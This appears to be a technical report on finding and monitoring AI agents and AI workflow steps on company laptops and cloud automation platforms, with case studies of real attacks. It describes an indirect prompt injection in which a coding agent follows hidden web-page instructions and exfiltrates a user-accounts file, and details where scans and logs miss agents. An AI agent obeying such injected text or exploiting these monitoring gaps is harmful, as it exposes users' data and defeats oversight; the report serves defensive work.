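| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each behavioural rule's fourth false alarm came from `npm install`. Both rules also missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Among the laptop's normal software, the broader rule flagged Claude Code, but also the Visual Studio Code editor and Windows Explorer.

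Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it performs, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed one of these two, which connects intermittently, in all five runs. They had also revised the program after seeing some of the cases. An early version raised a false alarm about the `git` loop. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use shared content-delivery networks, because it looked up names in the DNS cache incorrectly. The final test shows that the corrections work on the cases that prompted them, which is weaker evidence than success on new cases.

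The test also had only nine benign cases. None caused a false alarm, but even if the nine had been a random sample of office software, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate would extend to about 34%. They were not a random sample, so the test can't be used to estimate a company's false-alarm rate. The result for MCP servers is narrower still, because the component test and the agent that used MCP both ran the same well-known public server, whose command line is easy to recognise.

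Scans have the advantage of being quick and using little processor time. The median scan took 154 milliseconds and used about 0.4 seconds of processor time, counting work done in parallel. Hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

### What an hourly scan misses

In the main test, the scans took place within seconds of an agent starting, while the evidence was fresh. Canale and Soulis ran further experiments to measure how quickly that evidence fades.

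DNS cache entries expire. For three of the four providers on shared networks, the entry for the domain name lasted between two and five minutes. For OpenAI it lasted at most one minute, and in one of three trials the program never linked the connection to OpenAI. An agent that keeps its connection open doesn't look up the name again, so the connection can outlast the cache entry needed to identify it.

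Short-lived records severely limit what an hourly scan can detect. Suppose an agent opens one long connection at a random moment, and no other program looks up the same name. If the record lasts five minutes, the chance that the next scan finds it is 5 in 60, or about 8%. If it lasts one minute, the chance is under 2%. A commercial agent would still leave its installation and configuration files, so this mainly affects the detection of home-made agents.

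Scans can also miss agents that run intermittently. Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later, and used a new short-lived shell each time. Of 40 scans at irregular intervals, 15 (38%) detected the agent, and only four found the connection and a shell at the same instant. The connection alone was sufficient evidence because Anthropic has reserved addresses. If the provider had been on a shared network, detection would have required both the connection and a shell.

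If hourly scans were independent, an agent that worked steadily through eight of them would have about a 98% chance of being detected at the first rate and 57% at the second. An agent in daily use is therefore likely to appear in the results eventually, but a script that runs for five seconds each morning is unlikely to. The test program missed a script of that length.

The scan cannot detect some agents, however well it is timed. Virtual machines, containers and the Windows Subsystem for Linux keep their own lists of processes and connections, so agents inside them do not appear in the host's lists. The program cannot identify the model service when an agent reaches it through an unfamiliar relay whose address is written into the agent's code. The probable-agent rule requires a shell, so it misses agents that edit files or send web requests from within their own process.

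The catalogue needs constant upkeep. Canale and Soulis found that GitHub Copilot's command-line agent appeared in their results although it was not installed, because the version of Copilot inside Visual Studio Code had started using the same settings folder.

### Continuous recording with Sysmon

Many of these gaps come from checking once an hour. A program that records events as they happen can keep evidence of an agent that has already stopped. On Windows, this program is usually Microsoft's Sysmon (System Monitor). According to Microsoft, it logs the full command lines of each new process and its parent, and gives each process a unique identifier because Windows reuses process IDs. For a stdio server, the log entry would include the command that started it and the application that ran the command.

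Canale and Soulis suggest a rule for such records that flags a process when it looks up the name of a model service and then starts a shell. Sysmon can log name lookups together with the process that made them, if an administrator turns this on. The rule would not rely on the DNS cache, whose entries expire, and could catch a five-second script. It still requires a list of model services, so it too would miss the relay with an unfamiliar name. Canale and Soulis did not test the rule, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would produce on a developer's machine.

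Sysmon collects events but doesn't analyse them, so a company has to send them to a SIEM or another tool and write the rules itself. It also produces a lot of data, and it has no record of a configuration file that was already on the disk. Installing it should become easier. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Starts Testing Built-In Sysmon Monitoring in Windows 11* (2026) reported in February that test versions of Windows included it as an optional feature. Microsoft says the built-in version writes its events to the normal Windows event log.

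### Tracing agents from the Linux kernel

Research on Linux has gone further by using eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the operating system's kernel. The kernel checks these programs before running them, and they can record every new process or opened file without any change to the agent.

With Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, this approach extends to the conversation with the model. Their system attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic in common software libraries, and copies the text while it is readable. It also records program starts, file openings and connections by the agent and its descendants. It then links a model's answer to later actions in three ways:

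- The action comes from the agent's own process tree.
- It follows the answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It contains something from the answer, such as a file name or a command.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task. In one trial, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

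This design could also expose tool calls to stdio servers. The model's request for a tool and the result both pass through the conversation with the model, even though the MCP messages between client and server stay in a pipe. A defender could thus read the name and arguments of a local tool call without touching the pipe, provided that the system can decrypt the model traffic. (Zheng and colleagues did not test this with MCP.)

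Claude Code took an average of 2.9% longer with AgentSight running, in a test of three tasks that were each run three times with it and three times without. Studying a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer, and compiling a repository 0.4% longer. These figures are rough, because the 4.9% amounts to 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs.

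*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by fixed rules, without reading the conversation. The mark passes from a process to its children, to any file it writes to, and to any process that reads that file. When a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark too. This last rule deliberately marks too many processes, so that a short-lived helper process doesn't break the chain.

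In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. An ordinary application trace could not link the read to the script, because the second program was not part of the traced application. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two versions of its storage. It added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of an artificial workload of repeated process and file operations.

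Agent-Warden could show which files a local MCP server read or changed, because the server would inherit the mark from its host. It does not yet follow data through pipes or network connections, so it would miss the tool calls themselves. The company also has to specify which process is the agent, so it needs another method to find agents it doesn't already know about.

Decryption on the endpoint can also miss model traffic from programs written in Go or Rust. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in Argus, a system for blocking manipulated agents. Like AgentSight, Argus reads model traffic through functions in OpenSSL and compatible libraries. Go and Rust programs often contain their own encryption code, without those functions, and each kind would need its own adapter. Argus can still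 monitor what such programs do, but not what they send to the model. It takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, a one-off delay that is not comparable with the running overhead above.

All three groups ran their tests on Linux, while Canale and Soulis were concerned with Windows laptops. For now, the eBPF systems look best suited to Linux servers and development machines where a company knowingly runs agents and wants a detailed record of their actions.

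### Discovery by security vendors

Security companies have begun to add agent discovery to products that many organisations already run. In June, Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that a preview feature in Microsoft Defender could find more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS, as well as MCP servers.

Defender looks for specific products, including Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT Desktop and OpenClaw. According to Microsoft, Defender's inventory has one entry for each kind of agent that a given person uses on a given machine, so Claude Code appears only once even if somebody runs it in 15 project folders on the same laptop. Where Defender supports it, the inventory also lists the local and remote MCP servers in an agent's configuration.

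According to Microsoft's instructions, an entry can also show whether the agent is set to approve its own actions without asking the user. This may be more useful to a security team than knowing only that the agent is present. Discovery does not raise alerts by itself, but Shteinberg explains that a team can search the data and turn a search into a rule that flags, for instance, a new agent with risky settings on an administrator's machine.

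Defender is more convenient than Agent Detector for a company with the right licence and settings, which has nothing more to install. But it relies on a list of products, and Microsoft's documentation describes no method for finding a home-made script, which has no product name. The list does grow. According to Microsoft, a related page in its administration centre for office products at first covered only OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune, its management service. By November, Canale and Soulis also listed ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama, OpenCode and Claude Desktop.

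Defender can also block harmful activity while an agent is working, but only if the agent's maker provides hooks, which are points where outside software can inspect each step. Microsoft lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. For agents without hooks, a company would have to rely on Defender's ordinary protection against malicious programs.

CrowdStrike, another security company, sells a service for discovering AI applications, browser extensions, MCP servers and models on endpoints. It reports finding all four on its customers' endpoints but gives no figures for how common each is. Neither CrowdStrike nor Microsoft appears to have published a test of its discovery comparable to Canale and Soulis's, so a buyer cannot tell from the companies' material how many agents the products miss.

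### Privacy, and informing users instead of blocking

Any program that finds agents on staff laptops also monitors staff, but the methods vary widely in how much they collect. AgentSight copies prompts and answers, which may contain personal or confidential information, and passes parts of the record to another language model. Sysmon keeps full command lines, where developers sometimes put passwords. GitGuardian, which sells an inventory of agents and MCP servers, reads configuration files on the endpoint and sends only a summary to its own service, including the email address of the AI subscription to distinguish company accounts from personal ones.

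Agent Detector never reads prompts or the contents of documents. It removes recognisable secrets from command lines and records the name of a variable that holds an access key, but not the key. Even so, its hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis therefore treat how long the records are kept and who may search them as part of the design. They also note that French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and larger companies to consult their works council.

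When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window but does not stop the agent. The window lists the tools, marks the ones the company has approved and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close it, and Windows logs the acknowledgement. The window returns after every scan as long as the agent is there.

Canale and Soulis give several reasons for this choice. Most people who install an agent mean well and may not know that a policy exists. Blocking can push them towards personal devices, which the company can't monitor. Companies that want to block a program or a domain already have tools for it. These arguments are sensible for a first response to shadow AI but much weaker for hijacked access, where a notice to the user would do little to stop an attacker.

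Canale and Soulis did not measure whether the notice leads anyone to remove an agent or ask for approval, and people may learn to close a window that returns every hour. The logged acknowledgement is weak evidence, because any program running under the user's account could write the same entry. Canale and Soulis recommend informing the staff first, then starting with a silent trial on a small group to count the false alarms before the program interrupts anyone.

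## Why an AI step inside a workflow looks like an ordinary integration

Endpoint tools detect processes, connections and configuration files on company machines. A workflow that runs on a vendor's servers leaves none of these. An employee builds it in a web browser, and it then runs even when every company laptop is off. Evidence of an AI step has to come from the applications that the workflow connects, or from the vendor.

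### From a support ticket to a reply

Suppose Maria, who works in customer support, builds a workflow in Zapier. Whenever a customer submits a ticket, the workflow looks up the customer's record, has a language model draft a reply, and emails it to the customer. The company's help desk, customer database and mail system are all cloud services.

| Step | Who sends the request | Credential | Where a record appears |
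|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket arrives | The help desk's server, to Zapier | Maria's help desk connection | Help desk, Zapier run history |
| Customer lookup | Zapier's server, to the customer database | Maria's database connection | Database audit log, Zapier run history |
| Model call | Zapier's server, to the model provider | Zapier's own account, or the company's API key | Zapier run history, and the company's provider account if it supplied the key |
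| Email | Zapier's server, to the mail system | Maria's mail connection | Mail log, Zapier run history |

These requests do not cross the company's own network, so its proxy and IDS cannot record them. Zapier sends its requests from Amazon's us-east-1 region, and the addresses change as it adds machines, though customers on paid plans can get a fixed address. Every request also carries the header `User-Agent: Zapier`, which Zapier suggests using to let its traffic through a firewall. The header helps sort logs, but any program can send it, so it does not prove where a request came from. The header is also the same whether or not the workflow contains an AI step.

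The customer database records a read by the connection that Maria set up. Depending on the application, the entry may name the Zapier integration or Maria herself, because an OAuth token usually acts for the person who granted it. An investigator could then find entries under Maria's name for customer records read at three in the morning while she was on holiday.

### Adding an AI step to a workflow that had none

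Suppose Maria's first version had no model. It sent one of five standard replies, depending on the category the customer picked. In March she replaces those replies with the AI step.

| Record | After the change |
|---|---|
| Help desk log | Same |
| Customer database log | Same read, by the same connection |
| Mail log | Same sender and connection, different message text |
| Zapier's event for each finished run | Same fields |
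| Zapier audit log | One new entry, showing that Maria published a new version |
| Zapier run history | An extra step in every run, with the data sent and received |
| Company's account with the model provider | New requests, but only if the company supplied the key |
| Company network | Maria's browser session while she edits, and nothing when the workflow runs |

Adding an AI step doesn't change the database log, because the workflow was already fetching the customer's record. The model receives a copy of data that an approved integration has read, and the database is not involved in that second transfer. This is the kind of unmarked AI decision described earlier.

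Zapier's *Set up log streams to monitor Zap activity* lists every field in the event for a finished run: the format version, the type of asset, the workflow's ID, the run's ID, its status, its start time, any error message, and the owner's name, email address and ID. A security team that receives only these events cannot tell the March version from the one before it.

The audit log is slightly better because it shows that something changed. Zapier's audit event schema includes who acted, when, and the name of the workflow. It has no standard field for the steps in a new version, although one field, `context`, varies by event type. Someone would still have to open the workflow to learn whether the change added an AI step or corrected a typo.

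The AI step may be easier to notice on the bill. Zapier charges by the *task*, and it says a new AI step defaults to the most expensive class of models, which uses five tasks per run. With 2,000 tickets a month, Maria's change would add 10,000 tasks a month. Busy workflows without AI can also use many tasks, so a jump in usage is only a reason to investigate. The time between the database read and the email will probably also grow by a few seconds, but a slow mail server would have the same effect.

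### The same workflow on the company's own server

A company can also run n8n itself, since n8n is available both as a hosted service and in a community-licensed version that organisations can install, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. If Maria's workflow runs on a company server, the customer lookup, the model call and the email all leave from that server, and the company's firewall or proxy can record each destination.

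This makes the March change much easier to notice, because watching one server with a known purpose is far simpler than finding agents in all of an office's traffic. If the n8n server has never contacted a model provider, its first connection to one is good evidence that somebody has added an AI node, or an ordinary web-request node that calls a model. With TLS inspection, the company could also read the prompt and the answer.

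The network record does not show which workflow made the request, because every workflow on the server uses the server's address. An investigator would have to match the time of the connection with n8n's record of runs, which becomes difficult if several AI workflows run at once. If the model runs on the same server, there may be no network traffic to record. If the server already contacts a model provider every day, adding another AI node changes only the volume of traffic.

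If n8n hosts the workflow, the company loses this view, as it does with Zapier. After finding criminals using n8n addresses in emails, Talos recommended an immediate alert when an endpoint contacts an automation platform's domain, such as n8n.cloud, outside the organisation's authorised workflows. Such an alert could catch Maria's browser session while she builds the workflow from a company laptop, but not the thousands of runs that follow or a session from her home computer.

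### Model steps with a fixed place and agents that choose tools

Maria's AI step only receives the ticket and the customer's record and returns text. The workflow then always sends the email. In an agent node, the model chooses the next action instead.

Make, a Zapier competitor that calls its workflows *scenarios*, recommends different designs for three kinds of work. A standard scenario suits fixed logic, such as syncing data between services. A scenario with an AI app suits tasks like translation, whose input and output formats are known in advance. A scenario with an agent suits judgement calls and varied inputs. Make's examples of jobs for an agent include sorting support tickets, but a fixed model step can also do this by returning a category for the next step to use. Whether the model can choose an action therefore matters more to a defender than what the task is called.

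According to Zapier, its "AI by Zapier" step only answers a prompt until someone adds a tool, which turns the same step into an agent. An inventory that lists only step names would not distinguish the two.

Suppose Maria gives her AI step three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send email. For each input of each tool, she can set a fixed value, give the model a list to choose from, or let the model write the value. She might fix the email's recipient as the customer who opened the ticket and let the model write the message. The workflow's settings show everything the agent could do, but not what it did for a particular ticket.

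Unlike with the fixed step, the application logs may now change. The database might record one lookup for a simple ticket and six for a complicated one, and there might be refunds that no rule had triggered. Ordinary workflows with many branches also vary, so this is weak evidence of an agent. Zapier's run history provides stronger evidence, in an Activity tab that lists each tool the model called, what it did and whether it succeeded.

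Zapier can pause a run and ask a person to approve a tool call, but this setting is off by default for each new tool. By default, the step also pauses when it reaches 75 tasks in a run, a limit that users can raise to 500. Zapier handles tool approvals with the same mechanism as its other human reviews, and the audit log has events for approved and denied reviews. If those events cover tool approvals, as seems likely, a refund that needs approval would leave an audit entry that an unsupervised refund would not.

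### Workflow products as MCP clients and servers

A workflow product acts as an MCP client when one of its steps calls tools on someone else's server. Zapier can connect to a remote MCP server over Streamable HTTP or an older method, and authenticate with OAuth or a secret token. In Make, an agent can choose among MCP tools, individual app actions and whole scenarios. Make encourages teams to add the MCP servers they already use in assistants such as Claude and Cursor.

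A company can use the same MCP server through two routes. When an employee calls it from Claude Code on an office laptop, the company's proxy can record the connection. When a Make scenario calls it, the request leaves from Make's servers and the proxy records nothing. The MCP server's own log may hold both calls, but if an outside company runs the server, the defender may have no access to that log.

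A workflow product can also act as an MCP server by offering its workflows as tools. If an employee asks Claude to send a customer a renewal reminder, Claude can call Make's server, which runs a scenario that sends the email. The mail system records Make's usual connection, just as it would if a schedule had started the scenario.

Records of such a call can be hard to match. With OAuth, a call that runs a scenario times out after 25 seconds, but Make lets the scenario continue for up to 40 minutes. So the AI application's record could end with a timeout even though the email goes out half an hour later. Make returns an execution ID with the timeout, which an investigator can use to find the rest of the run.

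One of Make's connection methods also puts the API key in the web address. A proxy that decrypts traffic and logs full addresses would log a working key. Make offers a version that sends the key in a header, which is safer if the client supports it.

n8n's *Stream logs to external systems*, as it stood in December 2026, describes the most detailed record of incoming MCP calls among these products. Each entry holds the user whose credentials the client used, the tool, the workflow it acted on, whether the call succeeded, and the client's self-reported name. Clients that connect through OAuth also have a registered ID that stays the same from call to call. For clients with an API key, the name is the only identifier of the client software, and n8n warns that it is neither verified nor unique.

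These entries cover only the MCP server for the whole n8n installation. A user can also turn a single workflow into an MCP server with the MCP Server Trigger node, and calls to that node produce no MCP audit events. A company that counts MCP use from the audit log would miss those calls.

Zapier turns on its MCP server feature by default for every account, including Enterprise ones, and any user can create a server unless the company has restricted access. A company that approves Zapier for ordinary automation therefore also gives staff a way to let outside agents act through their app connections. The audit log records when someone creates an MCP server or adds a tool to it, but Zapier's list of audit events has no entry for tool calls, which appear in a separate History tab.

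### What the products record, and for how long

Every vendor keeps a history of runs, which can include the data that passed through each step, and an audit log of administrative changes. The run history contains better evidence of AI use but usually expires first.

| Product | Run details last | Audit log lasts | Export to a SIEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Starter 7 days, Pro 30 days, Enterprise no time limit, all with a cap on the number of runs | As long as the receiving system keeps it | Enterprise plan, hosted or self-hosted |
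| Zapier | 29 to 69 days, or 7 to 30 days if an Enterprise customer sets its own limit | 6 months on Team, 12 months on Enterprise | Enterprise plan |
| Make | Free 7 days; Core, Pro and Teams 30 days; Enterprise 60 days | 12 months, Enterprise plan only | A SIEM can fetch the audit log through a programming interface |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. The n8n run-history figures come from *See logs for past one months*, a forum thread about version 1.107.4, but n8n's documentation already mentioned version 2.49.0 in December 2026. Make's figures come from an undated answer that quotes the company's pricing page in another forum thread, *Need to recover logs from an execution dating back 31 days*. Zapier's retention periods come from its own help pages, which are also undated.

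In n8n, the cap on the number of saved runs can matter more than the limit on how long they are kept. An Enterprise customer on the hosted service keeps up to 50,000 runs, so a company with 5,000 runs a day would have about ten days of history. Companies that host n8n themselves set their own limits.

n8n can send a separate event to a SIEM when a model produces an answer, when an agent calls a tool, and when a workflow searches a document store. None of the other vendors' export documentation describes anything this specific. However, n8n's documentation does not describe the fields in these events, so a buyer can't tell from it whether they include prompts. A setting that removes personal details applies only to audit events, so a company should check what the AI events contain before sending them to a shared log.

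A company could also miss the AI events by copying n8n's sample SIEM configuration, which subscribes to audit and workflow events. The AI events belong to a different group, so the company would receive a record of each run's start and finish but nothing about the model.

Zapier's run history shows which app each step used and the data that went in and came out. It also keeps a detailed log of web requests for up to seven days, according to Zapier's *View specific Zap run details*. Someone who looks in time can reconstruct what Maria's AI step received and wrote. After 69 days at most, the prompts and answers would be gone from the history, though the audit log would still show that she published a new version in March.

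In August 2026, Stych (2026) announced in *New* that Zapier could send its audit log to a SIEM, with more than 45 types of event covering administration and configuration. Zapier's exported run events contain only the outcome, as described above, so the evidence of AI use stays in Zapier's own interface. The export starts only when a customer sets it up, and it can't deliver earlier events.

**Make.** A scenario's history includes the output of each module (step) and a log of who edited the scenario, according to Make's *Scenario history*. For an agent, Make says the output includes the execution steps, with the tool used in each, and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). The new agent module has been in open beta since February 2026, so these details may change.

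Make's article *Agent observability 2026* (August 2026) promotes a panel showing the agent's reasoning as a way to learn why it made each decision. The list of tool calls is firmer evidence, because the reasoning is text that the model wrote and may leave out what influenced the decision.

Getting this detail out of Make takes extra work. The spreadsheet export of a scenario's history includes each run's status, time, author, duration and number of operations, plus a link to the full record. The article's suggested daily export contains similar fields and no tool calls. Make's *Audit logs* describes a log of user activity, such as edits to scenarios, and Make's developer page *Audit Logs* explains how another program can retrieve it.

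In August 2026, Make announced two changes that affect what administrators can learn. The audit log now records when someone uses another person's connection or key, and on every plan the owner gets an email. But staff can also build scenarios in private spaces. According to Make's *More visibility, more control* (2026), Enterprise administrators can choose to see these scenarios' names, modules and credit use, but not their run history. An administrator could learn that an employee has an AI module in a private space, but not which customer records it has processed.

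**Microsoft.** Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, holds the records for Power Automate and for Copilot Studio, which is used to build agents. Microsoft lists events for creating, editing and deleting a Power Automate *flow*, its name for a workflow, and developers can retrieve them through a programming interface. An undated Microsoft page also describes a log table with a field for the names of a flow's connectors. A new AI connector in that field would reveal Maria's change without anyone opening the flow, but this would only work for AI steps that appear as connectors.

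According to Microsoft, conversations with a Copilot Studio agent produce the same type of audit record as Copilot in Word, but the application's name in the record includes the agent's ID. CIAOPS's June blog post *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that the record shows that a conversation happened and which files it touched, but not the wording of the prompt. Microsoft says compliance managers can read the transcripts in a separate part of Purview. Microsoft's examples of Copilot audit records include Copilot in Word, notes in Teams and a Copilot Studio agent, but not a prompt step inside a Power Automate flow, so it is unclear whether such a step produces one.

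Microsoft Purview keeps records of administrative changes to Copilot agents for 180 days, or 365 days with an E5 licence, according to Topedia's undated blog post *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*.

### Documentation is weaker evidence than a test

Most of what is known about these logs comes from the vendors' own descriptions, and at least one was wrong. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, changed settings on Copilot Studio agents and found that some changes did not produce the audit events Microsoft documented. Datadog noticed this by accident while researching a phishing technique, and similar gaps may exist in any of the four companies' products.

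There is also little evidence on how well a defender could use the logs. Sohail's network experiment and Canale and Soulis's laptop tests did not include a workflow product, and the vendors' logging documentation gives no detection rates. A controlled test would add AI steps to some of a set of workflows and ask analysts to identify those workflows from the exported logs alone. With only Zapier's run events, analysts should do no better than chance unless they can use something indirect, such as an error message, because no field in the events shows whether a workflow has an AI step. With n8n's AI events, they should do very well if the company has subscribed to those events.

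A company can run a small version of this test on its own products in an afternoon. It would set up a harmless workflow with invented customer data and run it once without a model, once with a fixed AI step and once with an agent that has two tools. Comparing what reaches the SIEM after each run would show which of the documented events arrive and whether they contain customer data that the company would not want there.

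## Trusted domains and credentials in recorded attacks

Security filters can't examine everything closely, so they let a lot of activity through based on where it appears to come from. A mail filter may accept links to a well-known business domain, a developer may install a package with a familiar company's name, and a cloud application normally accepts any request with a valid token. Anyone who controls the domain, package or token benefits from this trust, and an attacker can gain control without causing any change that the filter would detect.

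Attackers have exploited each of these kinds of trust since 2025. The attacks took place on real systems, unlike the simulated traffic and synthetic agents described earlier. Most of the accounts come from security vendors or companies involved in the incidents, so they are better evidence of what the logs contained than of how common such attacks are.

### Automation links in phishing emails

Anyone can open a free developer account on n8n's hosted service and get a subdomain. The user can then create a *webhook*, a web address that starts a workflow when it receives a request, and the workflow can return a web page. Someone who clicks a webhook link in an email may therefore see a page on n8n's domain whose content comes entirely from a stranger.

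In April 2026, Cisco Talos reported that attackers had misused these links from October 2025 to March 2026. One campaign sent emails that claimed to share a OneDrive folder. The link led to a page with a CAPTCHA (a test to block automated visitors) and then a download button. The file came from another host, but to the browser it appeared to come from n8n. The file installed an altered version of Datto's remote management software, which IT departments use to control computers remotely. A second campaign used a similar product from ITarian.

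The Datto program then connected to a relay on Datto's own domain. A proxy log could show a visit to an automation platform followed by contact with a management service, both of which many companies use legitimately. The endpoint had stronger evidence, because a file posing as a document had started PowerShell commands and created a scheduled task.

Other senders used webhooks to track who opened their emails. They embedded an invisible image whose URL included the recipient's email address, so loading the image sent that address to the webhook.

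In Talos's examples, the attackers used the platform's web addresses but not its AI nodes, and no language model was involved. The attackers could have done much the same on any service that lets outside users publish pages under its domain.

Talos found nearly eight times as many emails with n8n webhook links in March 2026 as in January 2025 (an increase of about 686%). The count covers all emails with such links, malicious or not, and Talos does not give the total or the malicious share. Talos attributes the increase partly to misuse, but legitimate use of n8n may also have grown over those 14 months, so the figure does not measure the growth of attacks.

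Talos advises against blocking whole automation platforms because this would disrupt legitimate work. It recommends alerts for contact with a platform outside authorised workflows, and for large volumes of traffic to a platform from unexpected internal machines. It also encourages companies to share the webhook address patterns, file fingerprints and domains they find in attacks.

A company that doesn't use n8n should be able to set up the alert for unauthorised contact easily. A company that uses the hosted service can authorise its own subdomain and treat the others as unfamiliar, without decrypting any traffic.

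The alert would still produce false alarms, for example when a supplier uses n8n for an ordinary web form. An employee who opens an email with a tracking image could also set it off. Talos gives no false-alarm rate. The alert can't distinguish a phishing victim from an employee building an unapproved workflow, so an analyst would have to check whether the visit began with an email link or a login to n8n's editor.

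### Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers of its owner, Salesloft, connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. The tokens let the attacker query customers' Salesforce data without a password. The theft did not depend on manipulating the chat agent's language model and could have happened through any integration whose supplier stored tokens.

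According to Google's threat researchers, the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials and had searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

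Salesloft at first told customers that the problem did not affect anyone without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer who relied on the first notice could have stopped investigating too early.

Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions possible access to the data of "a small number of customers", while Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Both may be correct, since several hundred companies can be a small share of Salesforce's customers, and some of the potentially affected organisations may have lost no data.

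Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that was among the victims, published a detailed timeline from its logs:

| Time (UTC) | What the logs showed |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | A login with the integration's credential from an Amazon cloud address, and a request for a list of the kinds of data in the account |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Another login from the same address, and a broad query of support cases |
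| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counts of accounts, contacts and users, and queries about how the support team worked |
| 16 August, 19:26 | Another login, followed by a count of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | A login from a new address at the hosting company DigitalOcean, and the start of a bulk export 33 seconds later |
| 17 August, 11:15 | The end of the export, and deletion of the export job 24 seconds later |

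The credential was valid and belonged to an approved integration. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a related campaign in which callers tricked staff into authorising a malicious application. It explains that the application's activity can look like a trusted integration's because Salesforce itself issues the tokens, and that this activity also bypasses many usual defences, such as multi-factor authentication and login monitoring.

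Even so, logs could show differences between the attacker's activity and Drift's. Google and Salesloft published the names that the attacker's software used to identify itself, including those of common Python libraries. Such names are easy to change, so the network address is a better clue. Salesloft had a list of the addresses that Drift used, and told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect.

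An alert based on that list could have flagged the first login on 12 August, four days and 13 hours before the export began. Alerting only on bulk exports would have left less than four minutes to react.

Cloudflare doesn't report receiving either kind of alert. It learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had posted a notice when it cut Drift's connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication that its own data was involved. Salesforce says its security teams detected "unusual activity" but doesn't specify what was unusual. The published evidence shows how a company could have found the attacker, but not which log entry led to the discovery.

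Deleting the export job removed the most direct evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues advised other customers to review the activity of the Drift connection's user, the Drift application's logins, and the Salesforce events that record queries. They also suggested asking Salesforce for the attacker's exact queries, which would help companies with incomplete records.

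These requests went directly from the attacker's machines to Salesforce, so a victim's proxy could not record them. Cloudflare acknowledges that logs of traffic between outside services can be hard to collect, but considers them essential for a security team.

Okta, which sells login and identity services, also used Drift but kept the attacker out. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved addresses, so attempts to use a stolen Drift token failed. Okta found these attempts only after it learned of the compromise and searched its logs.

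Address restrictions are possible only if the application offers them, and Okta says many applications don't. They also work best when the integration has a short, stable list of addresses, so a Zapier customer would need the fixed address mentioned earlier. Allowing all of Amazon's addresses would be a poor substitute, because the attacker's first login to Cloudflare's account came from one of them.

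Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends tying each token to the software that received it. One method, DPoP, requires the software to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This would stop the kind of replay seen here, but not an attacker who could also copy or use the key on the supplier's servers.

Most of the other advice was about limiting the damage. Google and the FBI told companies to review their integrations and replace the credentials. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers had shared while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them. Salesloft revoked the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other applications with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

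Vetting suppliers in advance might not have helped. The security chief of one affected company told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed the company's security questionnaire, and probably those of hundreds of other customers.

Similar thefts followed. In October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier of business software, and Okta again avoided a breach. Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that a June 2026 breach at Klue, a market-intelligence company, exposed Salesforce data belonging to several customers, including the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

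SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes all three thefts to one criminal group. It also reports that Microsoft has improved Defender for Cloud Apps to detect suspicious OAuth activity in near real time.

Okta argues that unusual access is much easier to detect when an integration normally connects from the same place. This should apply to AI agents too. An agent's normal behaviour is hard to define because its queries may vary from one task to the next, but a hosted agent can still connect from a fixed address.

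### An MCP server that copied users' email

Companies use Postmark to send email from their applications. Postmark offered the code for an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published the server on npm, the package registry. Someone else used that code to publish an npm package called `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's developer controlled.

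The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The developer did not reply when Koi contacted them, but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies would continue to forward email until users removed them.

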